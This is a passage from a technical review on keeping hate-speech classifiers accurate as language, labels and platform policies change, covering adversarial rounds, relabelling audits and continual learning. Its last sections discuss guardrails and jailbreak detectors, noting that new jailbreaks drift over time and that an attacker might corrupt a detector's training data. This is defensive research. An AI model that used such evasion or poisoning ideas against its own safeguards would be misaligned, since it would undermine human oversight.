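For ε = 5%, ε²/8 is about 0.03%, far below the 2.75% that three rounds guarantee. A fourth or fifth round could still help in practice, but the proof rules out any guarantee that the error will keep shrinking towards zero. In simulations on images and natural language inference, the vote's error also levelled off above zero, even though the experimenters had chosen the data so that a perfect classifier existed.

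A more elaborate design gives a better guarantee, of order ε³. The team runs three rounds and combines the classifiers in a vote, then has annotators look for errors in that vote and uses those errors to start another three rounds. After a third set of three rounds, the team combines the three votes in a final vote. With ε at 5% and the constants ignored, ε³ is 0.0125%, compared with 0.25% for ε². This design requires nine rounds of annotation and nine classifiers to run on every post.

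The theory's 11ε² limit assumes that the ordinary data in the mix resembles the posts the classifier will be used on. If it doesn't, the same derivation raises the limit by up to 8ε*d*, where *d* measures how much any two classifiers' rate of agreement can differ between the two kinds of data. With ε at 5%, a *d* of 0.1 adds up to four percentage points to the original 2.75%. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when adversarial rounds are added to outdated data.

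Even that assumes annotators can find a fair sample of the classifier's errors on today's posts, which they can't do if they don't know this month's slang. The theory also assumes that the correct labels stay fixed, so it doesn't apply to label drift.

### Wrong labels accumulate

As a classifier improves, annotators' mistakes make up a growing share of its apparent failures, and retraining on those failures puts the wrong labels into its training data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong labels, and the classifier gets all 50 right but makes real mistakes on 50 others. A team that collects every disagreement between the classifier and the labels gets 100 apparent failures, half of which are mislabelled items.

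If half of the adversarial examples are mislabelled, and the team mixes them in equal parts with ordinary data that is 5% mislabelled, 27.5% of the new training mix has wrong labels.

Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of randomly labelled items exceeds ε, those items soon take up a substantial part of the training mix, because no classifier can learn to predict random labels. Hate-speech data is especially prone to this problem because some texts have no settled label, and annotators in the later DynaHate rounds agreed only moderately. Careful checking can remove labelling mistakes, but it can't settle cases on which informed people disagree. It is better to keep such cases out of the adversarial training data or store them with every annotator's label.

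### The Dynabench models on real posts

*Hatevolution* (2025) is the most direct test of whether adversarial rounds help with hate speech over time, because it includes four classifiers from the DynaHate project. Di Bonaventura and colleagues call them r1 to r4 and describe r1 as trained on the first round of adversarial data. They found that r2, r3 and r4 did worse than r1 on the dated Reddit posts, and concluded that adversarial training does not make models more robust to change.

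But r1 almost certainly had no adversarial training. Its model card, Facebook's *LFTW R1 Target*, identifies it as the "R1 Target" model, the one annotators tried to fool in round 1. Vidgen and colleagues trained that model only on 11 public datasets. The scores are also consistent with this. In *Hatevolution*, r1 has a macro F1 of 0.62 on HateCheck, close to the 60% accuracy that Vidgen and colleagues report for their first target model. Their second, whose training data included the round-1 entries, was about 84% accurate.

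The comparison is more useful because r1 shows how the classifier did before any adversarial rounds, while r4 had the entries from rounds 1 to 3 but not round 4. The table gives macro F1 on all the tests in *Hatevolution*.

| Test | r1: no rounds | r2: round 1 | r3: rounds 1–2 | r4: rounds 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck (written) | 0.624 | 0.830 | 0.921 | 0.949 |
| Dynabench (written to fool models) | 0.583 | 0.702 | 0.812 | 0.810 |
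| Implicit Hate Corpus (real posts) | 0.615 | 0.638 | 0.618 | 0.649 |
| HateXplain (real posts) | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Reddit, average of 2017–2022 | 0.598 | 0.553 | 0.564 | 0.592 |
| Sentences with and without new words | 0.645 | 0.593 | 0.544 | 0.574 |

From r1 to r4, the score rose by 33 points on HateCheck and 23 on Dynabench. It rose by only about three points and one point on the two collections of real posts, and did not rise on the Reddit posts. This is much like the pattern in question answering, except that here the adversarial data was added to a large ordinary dataset and did little harm.

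On Reddit, the r4 model beat r1 in 2017, 2018 and 2022 but lost to it in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Its biggest win, by 3.6 points, was in 2017, which has only about 120 posts but counts for a sixth of the Reddit average.

Pooling the years gives a firmer comparison. The printed F1 scores match, to within rounding, whole-number counts on 2,946 posts. With the adversarial data, r4 correctly flagged 277 toxic posts, 26 more than r1's 251, but it also raised 118 more false alarms. Compared with r1, r2 had 30 more correct flags and 238 more false alarms, while r3 had 21 fewer correct flags and 68 more false alarms.

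Adversarial training may just have made the models more likely to flag posts. Only 22% of the public data was hateful or toxic, compared with about half of the adversarial entries, and Vidgen and colleagues gave the round-2 entries heavy weight. A higher threshold would remove some false alarms, but also some correct flags. About 27% of the posts that r4 let through were toxic. The posts it only just flagged were probably toxic at least as often, so removing 118 false alarms would also remove at least about 44 correct flags. That would leave r4 with at most 233 correct flags, slightly fewer than r1. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

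### Other explanations for the Reddit result

The two projects define their categories differently. DynaHate counts only abuse aimed at group characteristics, while most attacks in the Reddit data target individuals. A classifier that learned DynaHate's definition well would miss most of those attacks.

This probably explains why all four models found fewer than a third of the toxic posts, but not the extra false alarms, which are posts that the Reddit annotators did not consider attacks on anyone. Machine translation might explain those, since translated Indonesian comments resemble neither the public datasets nor the annotators' entries.

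The Reddit posts are also a poor test of later language. Annotators began writing the DynaHate entries in September 2020, so most of the years in the test came before the adversarial data existed. *Hatevolution* lists June 2022 as the data cutoff for r1, r2 and r3, but this seems to be the upload date, since the file history of Meta's *roberta-hate-speech-dynabench-r3-target* (2022) shows that a developer added the model on 10 June 2022. Only the posts from 2021 and 2022 are reasonably new to all four models. Among those, r4 correctly flagged 14 more posts than r1 but raised 70 more false alarms, about the same trade-off as in the earlier years.

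The test of new words gives only weak evidence against adversarial training. When a recent coinage replaced an ordinary word, the r1 model changed its answer in 3.5% of sentence pairs, compared with 5.9% for r2, 5.0% for r3 and 6.5% for r4. In a set of about 340 pairs, that is 12 changes for r1 and 22 for r4, a difference that could be chance. The test also had no control for ordinary synonyms, so the adversarially trained models may just be more sensitive to any change of wording, which would be a natural result of training on contrast sets.

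More recent tests don't settle whether adversarial rounds help detectors handle unfamiliar text. In *HateBench* (2025), a detector trained on DynaHate had an F1 of 0.825 on text from language models, third among eight detectors and about level with Google's Perspective API at 0.821. TweetHate, trained on ordinary tweets, came first with 0.864. Adversarial training evidently doesn't ruin a detector for unfamiliar text, but the DynaHate detector and TweetHate differ in more than their training data, and *HateBench* has no version of the DynaHate detector from before the adversarial rounds. *PersonaHate* (2026), which trains detectors on synthetic posts written from the viewpoint of invented personas, still describes poor transfer between datasets as a common failure.

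### Hard examples and recent examples

An example is hard if the current classifier gets it wrong, and recent if it reflects how people write now. A rhetorical question that insults immigrants without using a slur may be hard, but someone could have written it 20 years ago. A post that uses a slur coined last month may be obviously hateful to every reader who knows the word. The classifier gets it wrong only because the word is missing from the training data, and a few dozen labelled examples might be enough to fix that.

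Adversarial rounds select for difficult examples. These examples are recent only when annotators use recent language, as they did in the emoji project. Random sampling picks up new words and topics as they appear, but it also collects many posts that the classifier already classifies correctly.

None of these studies compared a classifier trained on adversarial entries with one trained on newly sampled posts, using the same budget for each and testing both on posts from the following months. A maintainer with a stream of dated posts could do this with fairly little extra labelling, since both classifiers can be tested on the same random sample. The evidence so far favours using adversarial rounds to repair known weaknesses and sampling to keep up with changes in language. Before deploying a classifier retrained after an adversarial round, a team should compare it with the old one on a random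 sample of recent posts, counting both the extra hate it catches and the extra false alarms.

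## Relabelling old items when norms or policies change

Adding new examples to a dataset does not correct its old labels. Some of those labels become wrong through label drift, which can happen when a slur is reclaimed, a word becomes an insult, or a platform rewrites its policy. The old items then have to be relabelled. They also have to be relabelled if the original guidelines were wrong.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes an error in the annotation guidelines for the data behind Perspective API, the toxicity scorer made by the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotators could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. A rude joke that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic in the data but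 not under the definition.

### Which labels Meta's 2025 policy change reverses

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote the hate-speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, Schneider (2025) compared the old and new versions for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to such policies. The table shows how the change applies to some typical posts.

| Post | Old label | New label | Evidence |
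|---|---|---|---|
| Calls gay people mentally ill | Banned | Allowed | Explicit permission in the new rules |
| Calls a transgender person "it" | Banned | Allowed | Ban deleted; new guidance to moderators |
| Blames a group for spreading Covid-19 | Banned | Probably allowed | Ban deleted |
| Calls a religious group mentally ill | Banned | Banned | General ban on such insults remains |
| Compares Black people to farm equipment | Banned | Banned | Meta moved the example to another bullet point |
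| Denies the Holocaust | Banned | Banned | Ban remains |

Explicit permissions are the safest basis for relabelling. Deletions are weaker evidence because, according to The Independent, the public document only summarises moderators' far more detailed rules, which Meta usually keeps secret. Schneider lists the farm-equipment comparison as newly allowed, but The Independent found it under a different bullet point. Platformer's *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* is firmer evidence for the second row because it quotes the guidance to moderators.

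The new exceptions are also narrow. Poynter (2025) notes that Meta still generally bans insults about mental illness and exempts only those based on gender or sexual orientation. Fortune (2025) adds that slurs, blackface and Holocaust denial remain banned. A maintainer who searched a dataset for "mentally ill" and reversed every label would introduce new errors, so people have to read the posts.

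A dataset that uses its own definition of hate speech does not need to change just because Meta changed its rules. Even a dataset built for Meta's platforms may need two labels for one post because, according to Schneider, several of the newly allowed kinds of speech are illegal in most European countries. Storing the new label beside the old one, each with its guideline version, is safer than overwriting the old label, and it keeps the old labels available if the policy changes back.

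### Auditing before relabelling

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, and an audit shows whether it is worth doing.

1. Give every version of the guidelines a number and a date, and store both with each label.
2. Draw a random sample of old items.
3. Have annotators label it under the current guidelines without seeing the old labels.
4. About two weeks later, have the same people label the same items again under the same guidelines.
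5. Compare the share of labels that differ from the stored ones with the share that changed between the two new rounds.
6. Relabel the whole dataset, relabel only the affected items, or retire the set.

If hateful items are rare, the maintainer should sample hateful and non-hateful items separately and weight the results. In a dataset that is 7% hateful, a random sample of 400 would contain only about 28 hateful items.

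Step 4 matters because the same person may label the same text differently at different times. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 crowdworkers in the United States, all with English as their first language, labelled 50 texts as offensive or not and relabelled them two weeks later. They gave the same answer 74.4% of the time. An audit that relied on one such person would find that about a quarter of the labels had changed, even if the language and the rules had stayed the same.

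That figure is probably too high for an ordinary dataset, because the team chose texts on which the original annotators had disagreed. An earlier study on the same recruitment platform found a similar rate for hate speech, 74.5%. Few projects have the same people label items again. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 publications that reported doing so, among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

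Majority votes are more stable than individual labels. If each annotator's label changes 25% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority label of three annotators changes about 11% of the time. Annotators tend to make errors on the same difficult texts, so the real figure will usually be higher.

Repeat labelling is better at measuring how often annotators change their answers than at explaining why. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that a text is subjective if people disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, and ambiguous if they also contradict themselves. Two researchers read the texts and sorted them into such categories, but their categories did not match the measured agreement rates, and they agreed poorly with each other about the offensive-language texts (a kappa of 0.26).

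A change of annotators can also be mistaken for a change in norms. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined in the third round and marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Anyone comparing the new annotator's labels with older ones could have wrongly concluded that norms had become much stricter.

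After a policy change, a maintainer can test whether label differences come from the new policy or the new staff by having the new staff label part of the sample under the *old* guidelines. If they reproduce the stored labels, the policy explains the differences that appear under the new guidelines. The test works less well when a word's meaning has changed, since annotators can't forget what it means now. Bringing back some of the original annotators helps a little, though their views may have changed too.

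### An audit of 400 items

Suppose a maintainer audits 400 of 20,000 items after a change like Meta's, with three annotators per item and a majority vote. The new labels differ from the stored ones for 60 items, or 15%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400), or 3.5 percentage points. When the same annotators label the 400 items again, 32 labels (8%) change.

If the old labels were about as inconsistent as the new ones, the share of labels that really changed is

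*c* = (*d* − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*),

where *d* is the share that differs from the stored labels and *r* is the share that changes on repetition. Subtracting *r* removes apparent changes that are only inconsistency, and the divisor allows for real changes that inconsistency has hidden. The result is 0.07/0.84, or 8.3%. That is about 1,700 items in the full dataset, but the margin is now roughly five points, so the true number could be anywhere from 700 to 2,700.

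Splitting the sample by topic is more informative.

| Items | Audited | Differ from stored label | Change on repetition | Estimated real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About gender or sexual orientation | 80 | 36 (45%) | 8 (10%) | 44% |
| All others | 320 | 24 (7.5%) | 24 (7.5%) | 0% |

The maintainer can relabel the 4,000 or so items about gender and sexual orientation and leave the rest. At the 52 cents that Rahman and colleagues paid for three labels per tweet, this would cost about $2,100, compared with $10,400 for all 20,000 items. The audit would cost about $400. The estimate of zero outdated labels among the other 16,000 items has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so up to 800 of those labels may still be out of date.

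The direction of the changes can help check whether inconsistent labelling explains them. When the same people label the same items twice under the same rules, they should switch from hateful to non-hateful about as often as the reverse. If 34 of the 36 changes in the first row went from hateful to non-hateful, inconsistency would be an unlikely explanation. But a more lenient new team could produce the same imbalance, which is another reason to test new staff under the old guidelines.

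Relabelling everything makes sense when the changes are scattered across topics or when the basic definition has changed. Retiring a set is better when the posts have lost the context that annotators need, or when trained annotators can't agree under the new rules. These decisions have no standard cut-offs. A maintainer with a small budget should start with the test set.

### What happened when researchers relabelled older data

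Relabelling projects often change the definition and the annotators at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how many label changes are due to the passage of time. For *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), annotators relabelled 400 tweets from a well-known 2017 dataset of hateful and offensive language. They agreed with each other much more often when they had explicit criteria. Comparing the new labels with the original ones gave a negative Cohen's kappa, which means they agreed less than would be expected by chance. A more likely cause than seven years of changing norms, which could hardly produce that result alone, is that annotators in the two projects were answering different questions.

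*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) used three annotators to relabel an existing hate-speech dataset under the United Nations definition. The annotators could consult other posts by the same author, which the paper treated as helpful for judging hate but not proof of it, since someone who has posted hate once may also post harmless things. The new labels therefore reflect a new definition and extra context as well as corrected mistakes. The paper also did not simply drop items on which the annotators disagreed, which is good practice for any audit because disputed items are often the ones that a change in norms affects.

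*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a dataset's labels depend on who or what produced them. The researchers collected 10,166 user queries to the chatbot Vicuna. Four of the researchers did the labelling themselves, partly because the queries could contain personal information. They discussed every conflict until they agreed, and used GPT-4 to look for toxic queries they had missed. They ultimately labelled 7.1% of the queries as toxic.

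People did not label every query in ToxicChat. Perspective API gave about 4,700 queries such low scores that the team treated them as non-toxic without reading them. In a trial, this filter missed one of 48 toxic queries. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%. An audit should therefore sample the filtered queries separately from those that people labelled.

ToxicChat's labels have changed across versions, and even small revisions matter when toxic items are rare. The original test half has about 5,080 queries, of which about 360 are toxic. A revision of only 1% of the labels would affect about 51 queries, a number equal to 14% of the toxic queries. Anyone who publishes a ToxicChat score should therefore name the version.

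### Automatic scores age too

Many datasets contain scores from a program instead of human labels, and the program may change without notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested this with RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 text fragments that researchers use to see whether a language model continues them in a toxic way. Perspective, a program that scores toxicity, had scored the fragments before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number above the toxicity threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They call this a 49% decrease, although their counts give 46%.

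The changes also altered comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had used Perspective to score the output of 37 models. Rescoring the same output in April 2023 changed the measured share of toxic text for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd. Rescoring did not change the scores of recently added models, so the original ranking had mixed results from different versions of Perspective, even though HELM was only about six months old.

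Jigsaw retrained Perspective to correct weaknesses and biases, so the newer scores may be more accurate, though only human labels could settle that. The scores don't show that people had become more tolerant of the texts. The problem is that Jigsaw did not let users choose a fixed version and announced only some updates. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the date of every score. They also advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set, score it again whenever they add a model, and rescore all the earlier models if the control scores have changed.

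That remedy will soon be unavailable for Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and rules out direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to use these scores to keep studying Perspective's errors, but nobody will be able to score a new model's output on the same scale.

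A maintainer who still depends on Perspective should score the whole dataset once more before the service closes, so that all scores have the same date. People should then label a random sample under written guidelines. The maintainer can use those labels to see how any replacement differs from Perspective and which is more often right.

### Classifiers that read the policy

An ordinary classifier learns the rules from labelled examples rather than from the written policy, so a policy change requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an alternative, a pair of downloadable language models released in October 2025. The user gives either model a written policy and a text to classify, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning. The user can apply a new rule by editing the policy.

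This is especially useful just after a policy change, when few examples have the new labels. It could also reduce the work of relabelling. A maintainer could run the model over the whole dataset once with the old policy and once with the new one, then have people review the items on which the decisions differ. They should also review a random sample of the other items, because the model may give the same decision under both policies even when the correct label has changed.

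Accuracy is the main limitation. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models classified each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every decision was right. The larger model got 46.3% of texts completely right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 32.5% for the larger model's untuned version. This standard is strict, because if there were ten policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each. Even so, a platform that enforces many rules would see a lot of mistakes.

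The two models had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9% on ToxicChat, but OpenAI does not say which version of the labels it used. Both models scored 82.9% on the moderation dataset OpenAI published in 2022. For that test, OpenAI had to adapt one of its current policies to account for changes since 2022. This was reasonable for measuring how well a model follows a policy, but the score doesn't show how well the models apply the current version of that one policy.

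OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a safety reasoning model, and they take less computing power to run. In some of its recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. OpenAI often uses small classifiers to pick out texts that might break a rule, then runs the slower reasoning model only on those.

The model still needs to be tested, even when it explains its labels. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content that does not reflect the policy the model was given. The written policy may also be incomplete. A classifier given only Meta's public rules lacks the details in the moderators' guidance, so it could follow those rules exactly and still label items differently from the moderators.

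Each policy change therefore calls for new test labels, made by people who know the full rules. The test should include posts whose label has changed and similar posts whose label has not. For Meta's change, it could include a post calling gay people mentally ill and another saying the same of a religious group. A classifier still applying the old policy would wrongly flag the first post, and one that applied the new exception too broadly would wrongly allow the second.

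## Updating a classifier without losing what it knew

New examples and corrected labels have no effect until someone retrains the classifier. Training the current version a little further on the new posts alone takes the least computation, but it often makes the classifier worse at posts it used to handle well. This happens because the training changes the same internal numbers, called weights, that encode what the classifier learned before. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Continual learning means updating a model on data that arrives in sequence, without starting from scratch, and most research on it is about limiting forgetting.

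*Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (Senarath and Purohit, 2025) measures forgetting as the best score a classifier ever reached on an older task minus its score on that task after the last update. For example, a classifier whose accuracy on posts about Muslims peaked at 85% in March and fell to 70% in June, after training on posts about other groups, has a forgetting score of 15 percentage points.

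### Four ways to limit forgetting

Full retraining starts from the original language model and trains it on all the old and new posts. It requires the most computing power, and the maintainer has to keep the whole archive.

Replay keeps a small sample of old posts, called a buffer, and mixes it into the new training data. Training then tries to minimise

average loss on new posts + λ × average loss on stored posts,

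where the loss measures how wrong the classifier's answers are and λ sets how much the old posts count. With 4,000 new posts, 500 stored ones and λ = 1, each stored post has eight times the weight of a new one, much like the repeated entries in adversarial rounds. A buffer of fixed size gets thinner as tasks accumulate, since 500 places shared among ten tasks leave only 50 posts for each.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no posts. It adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for the old data:

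Σ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)²,

where *v*ᵢ is a weight's old value, *w*ᵢ is its new value and *F*ᵢ estimates how strongly the old answers depend on it. If λ is 1 and two weights both move by 0.5, a weight with an *F* of 4 adds 0.5 to the penalty, and one with an *F* of 0.1 adds 0.0125. Training therefore mostly changes the weights that the old answers depended on least.

Distillation penalises the new classifier for giving different answers from the old one on the same texts. A common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the old classifier's probability for each label and *q* is the new one's. If the old classifier gives "hateful" a probability of 90% and the new one gives it 60%, the penalty is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. It is zero if the two give the same probabilities. The texts need no human labels, because the old classifier's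 answers take their place.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists another family of remedies, which add a separate part to the network for each new task. The network grows with every task, so these methods suit a handful of tasks better than an endless series of updates.

These methods preserve old behaviour whether or not it is still right. After a policy change, some of it is wrong, and a maintainer wants the classifier to forget it. Stored posts are easy to correct. Relabelling a buffer of 500 would cost $260 at the 52 cents a post that Rahman and colleagues paid. With distillation, a maintainer can at least leave out the texts that the new policy affects. EWC doesn't allow this kind of selection, because its penalty protects weights rather than individual labels.

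### Early tests with hate speech

*Lifelong Learning of Hate Speech Classification on Social Media* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained a classifier to identify which of 42 American hate groups had posted a tweet. The groups belonged to 15 ideologies, which the classifier learned one at a time, in order of each ideology's earliest tweet. The table gives the average micro F1 (in percent) over all the ideologies learned so far. Micro F1 counts every tweet equally, so groups that tweet a lot dominate it.

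| Method | After 5 ideologies | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 16.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| EWC | 20.4 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| GEM | 31.0 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| Replay of random tweets | 44.4 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| Qian and colleagues' method | 49.8 | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| Training on all ideologies together | 67.1 | 37.2 | 38.6 |

GEM (gradient episodic memory) also stores old examples, but uses them to block any update that would raise the loss on them. With plain sequential training, the classifier's average score after five ideologies was 16.4, because it scored about 82 on the newest one and had forgotten the other four, scoring zero on each.

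EWC did little better. Qian and colleagues explain that it suits a series of similar tasks, whereas these ideologies had very few topic words in common. Random replay worked until the 1,000-tweet buffer held too few tweets per ideology, as the number fell from 200 to 67. The researchers' own method chose typical tweets for the buffer and added a KL penalty that kept the classifier's internal representation of each stored tweet close to the old one. The penalty raised the final score from 40.9 to 44.6, but after five ideologies the classifier did better without it, at 58.6, so the penalty was apparently unnecessary when the buffer held enough examples.

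Their method also beat training on everything together, which usually sets the upper limit on performance. Qian and colleagues point out that a classifier trained in sequence always does well on its latest task, which raises its average. Their method's macro F1, which counts large and small groups equally, was only 5.1%, so the classifier was probably recognising only a few prolific groups. The experiment also didn't test whether the classifier could tell hateful tweets from harmless ones, since all the tweets came from hate groups' accounts.

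*Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning* (Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues, 2023) describes a broader test, with 84 tasks from eight sources and 15 labelling schemes. A version of the language model BART learned the larger datasets in order of publication. It then had to learn new tasks from 16 examples. The scores are AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

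| Method | Right after learning each task | After the last task | New tasks, few examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.878 | 0.617 | 0.772 |
| EWC | 0.881 | 0.676 | 0.766 |
| BiHNet-Reg | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.819 |
| All tasks together, same design | – | 0.834 | 0.796 |
| All tasks together, simpler design | – | 0.873 | 0.816 |

BiHNet-Reg generates a small add-on module for each task and penalises changes to the modules for earlier tasks. It prevented most of the forgetting and was the best at learning new tasks, though by a small margin. Training on all the tasks together still gave the highest final scores.

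An ordinary moderation classifier would probably forget less than these experiments suggest. Omrani and colleagues ordered the datasets by when researchers published them, not by when people wrote the posts. The model also had to detect different things in different tasks, such as sarcasm in one and attacks on someone's identity in another. A moderation classifier mostly has to detect the same things while the language changes.

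The same problem affects the most dramatic figure in this literature. Senarath and Purohit trained BERT on comments about five kinds of target in turn, such as religion and disability, and its accuracy on the earlier ones fell by 77.3 points. But they treated hate based on religion and hate based on disability as different answers, so BERT may still have recognised many of the earlier comments as hateful but named the wrong target. Its final average accuracy was 12.9%, which is what a classifier would get if it scored about 65% on the last target and assigned every earlier comment to that target as well.

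Replaying 500 stored comments cut the loss from 77.3 points to about 16 or 17. Creating variants of those comments by swapping in related words from Wiktionary cut it to 3.5. Random swaps did almost as well (4.2 points) as swaps that accounted for a word's sense. Senarath and Purohit did not test simply repeating the stored comments, so the benefit may come more from extra copies than from new vocabulary.

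### Nine kinds of altered text

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same and changed only the text. They took toxic and harmless comments from an existing dataset and altered them in nine ways. Seven change the words, for example by repeating letters, masking them with asterisks or replacing a phrase with an abbreviation. The other two surround the comment with distracting or authoritative-sounding text. A BERT classifier learned the nine kinds of alteration one after another, with 2,584 training texts for each. The table gives its average accuracy on the kinds learned so far, averaged over four orders.

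| Method | After the first kind | After all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on everything so far | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Plain sequential training | 84.2 | 78.3 |
| Distillation (LWF) | 83.5 | 72.3 |
| EWC | 84.7 | 79.3 |
| GEM, the best earlier continual method | 83.9 | 81.0 |
| ContiGuard | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| ContiGuard without a language model's notes | 83.1 | 82.0 |

Full retraining beat all eight earlier continual-learning methods by at least 4.9 points. Distillation did worse than taking no precautions against forgetting. One possible reason is that a classifier that has learned only one kind of alteration is a poor teacher for the others.

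ContiGuard combines stored examples, a penalty that keeps the classifier's internal representations of those examples close to the old ones, and training that concentrates on the features that best separate toxic from harmless text. It also uses a language model to write notes on each text's probable meaning and any signs of toxicity. A note that "id10t" probably means "idiot" makes the text much easier to classify.

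Most of ContiGuard's lead comes from those notes rather than from forgetting less. It was already about three points ahead after the first kind of alteration, when there was nothing to forget. Without the notes it finished at 82.0, one point above GEM and four below full retraining. The fair comparison would be full retraining with the notes, which Kang and colleagues do not report. Given how much the notes helped ContiGuard, that combination might well have come first.

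The sequence is also artificial, because the alterations arrived one by one. On a real platform, several tricks circulate at once, old ones come back, and topics change at the same time. Depending on the order of the alterations, plain sequential training finished anywhere between 74.1 and 80.5. Kang and colleagues also tested the classifiers on NoisyHate, a collection of altered spellings written by real people, and ContiGuard again did best of the continual methods. It often did even better there when trained on only 20–60% of the artificial data. Kang and colleagues suggest that real alterations are milder.

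The experiment also lacks the main reason for avoiding full retraining, which is the amount of computation it takes. All nine training sets together contain about 23,000 short texts, a small job for a model the size of BERT. Continual methods are worth considering when the archive is enormous, when privacy rules or deletions have removed the old posts, or when only the trained classifier is available.

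### Full retraining in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates its guardrail, a classifier that screens the text going into and out of customers' language models. Sangfor retrains the classifier from scratch for each new threat. When the guardrail misses a new kind of harmful text, staff confirm the problem and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training texts, and software checks them and keeps 50–70%. Sangfor trains a fresh copy of the base model on all the texts it has kept from this and earlier updates. If the new version is bad, the company can discard it without affecting the next one.

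A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Training takes about six hours of each round on eight high-end processors. The model has 1.7 billion parameters, which makes it much larger than BERT but still small enough to retrain often.

The guardrail went through six such updates between April and June 2026. After the last one, its F1 on each of the five earlier threats was within 0.6 points of its score just after that threat's update. On six general safety benchmarks, no score ended more than 0.3 points below where it started. Ming and colleagues did not run the same six updates as plain sequential training, so it is unknown how much full retraining reduced forgetting.

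They also tested which new examples to keep. On the two threats they examined, training only on examples that the deployed guardrail got wrong or was unsure about gave an F1 eight or nine points lower than also keeping some easy examples. This fits the question-answering experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, in which training only on questions that had fooled a model gave worse results on outside data. A maintainer who wants to save computing time should drop some easy examples but not all.

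### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Full retraining still needs new labels, which usually cost more than the computing. Self-training avoids that cost by having the classifier label the new data itself.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tried this with jailbreaks. Their dataset has about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The self-training scheme was simple:

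1. People label the first month of prompts, and the detector learns from them.
2. Each week, the current detector labels all the new prompts.
3. Those prompts join the training set, with the detector's labels treated as correct.
4. The team retrains the detector on the whole set and uses it for the following week.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
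| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Training the detector on its own labels worked as well as training it on human ones, with no labelling cost after the first month. This is probably because a new jailbreak has a lot in common with earlier ones. The detector recognises the familiar parts, labels the prompt correctly, and learns the unfamiliar parts. The following week it can recognise prompts that contain only the newer parts.

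Self-training requires gradual change. With one week of human labels instead of a month, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is worse than the 2.0% missed by a detector that was never retrained. Retraining every two months instead of weekly raised the miss rate to 3.7%. Retraining each week on only the half of the prompts the detector was least certain about gave a miss rate of 2.2%, also slightly worse than never retraining. When Piet and colleagues tried two families of machine-generated jailbreaks unlike anything in the data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the ones that worked.

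The dataset may make the change look smoother than it is in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from combining just 76 templates with different harmful requests. The team sampled ten a day according to the templates' popularity on a website that collected them. Each template appears about 40 times on average, so the detector has many chances to learn it. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who did know might try to corrupt its training data. Sangfor still has a person confirm every new threat for this reason, even though it slows the process.

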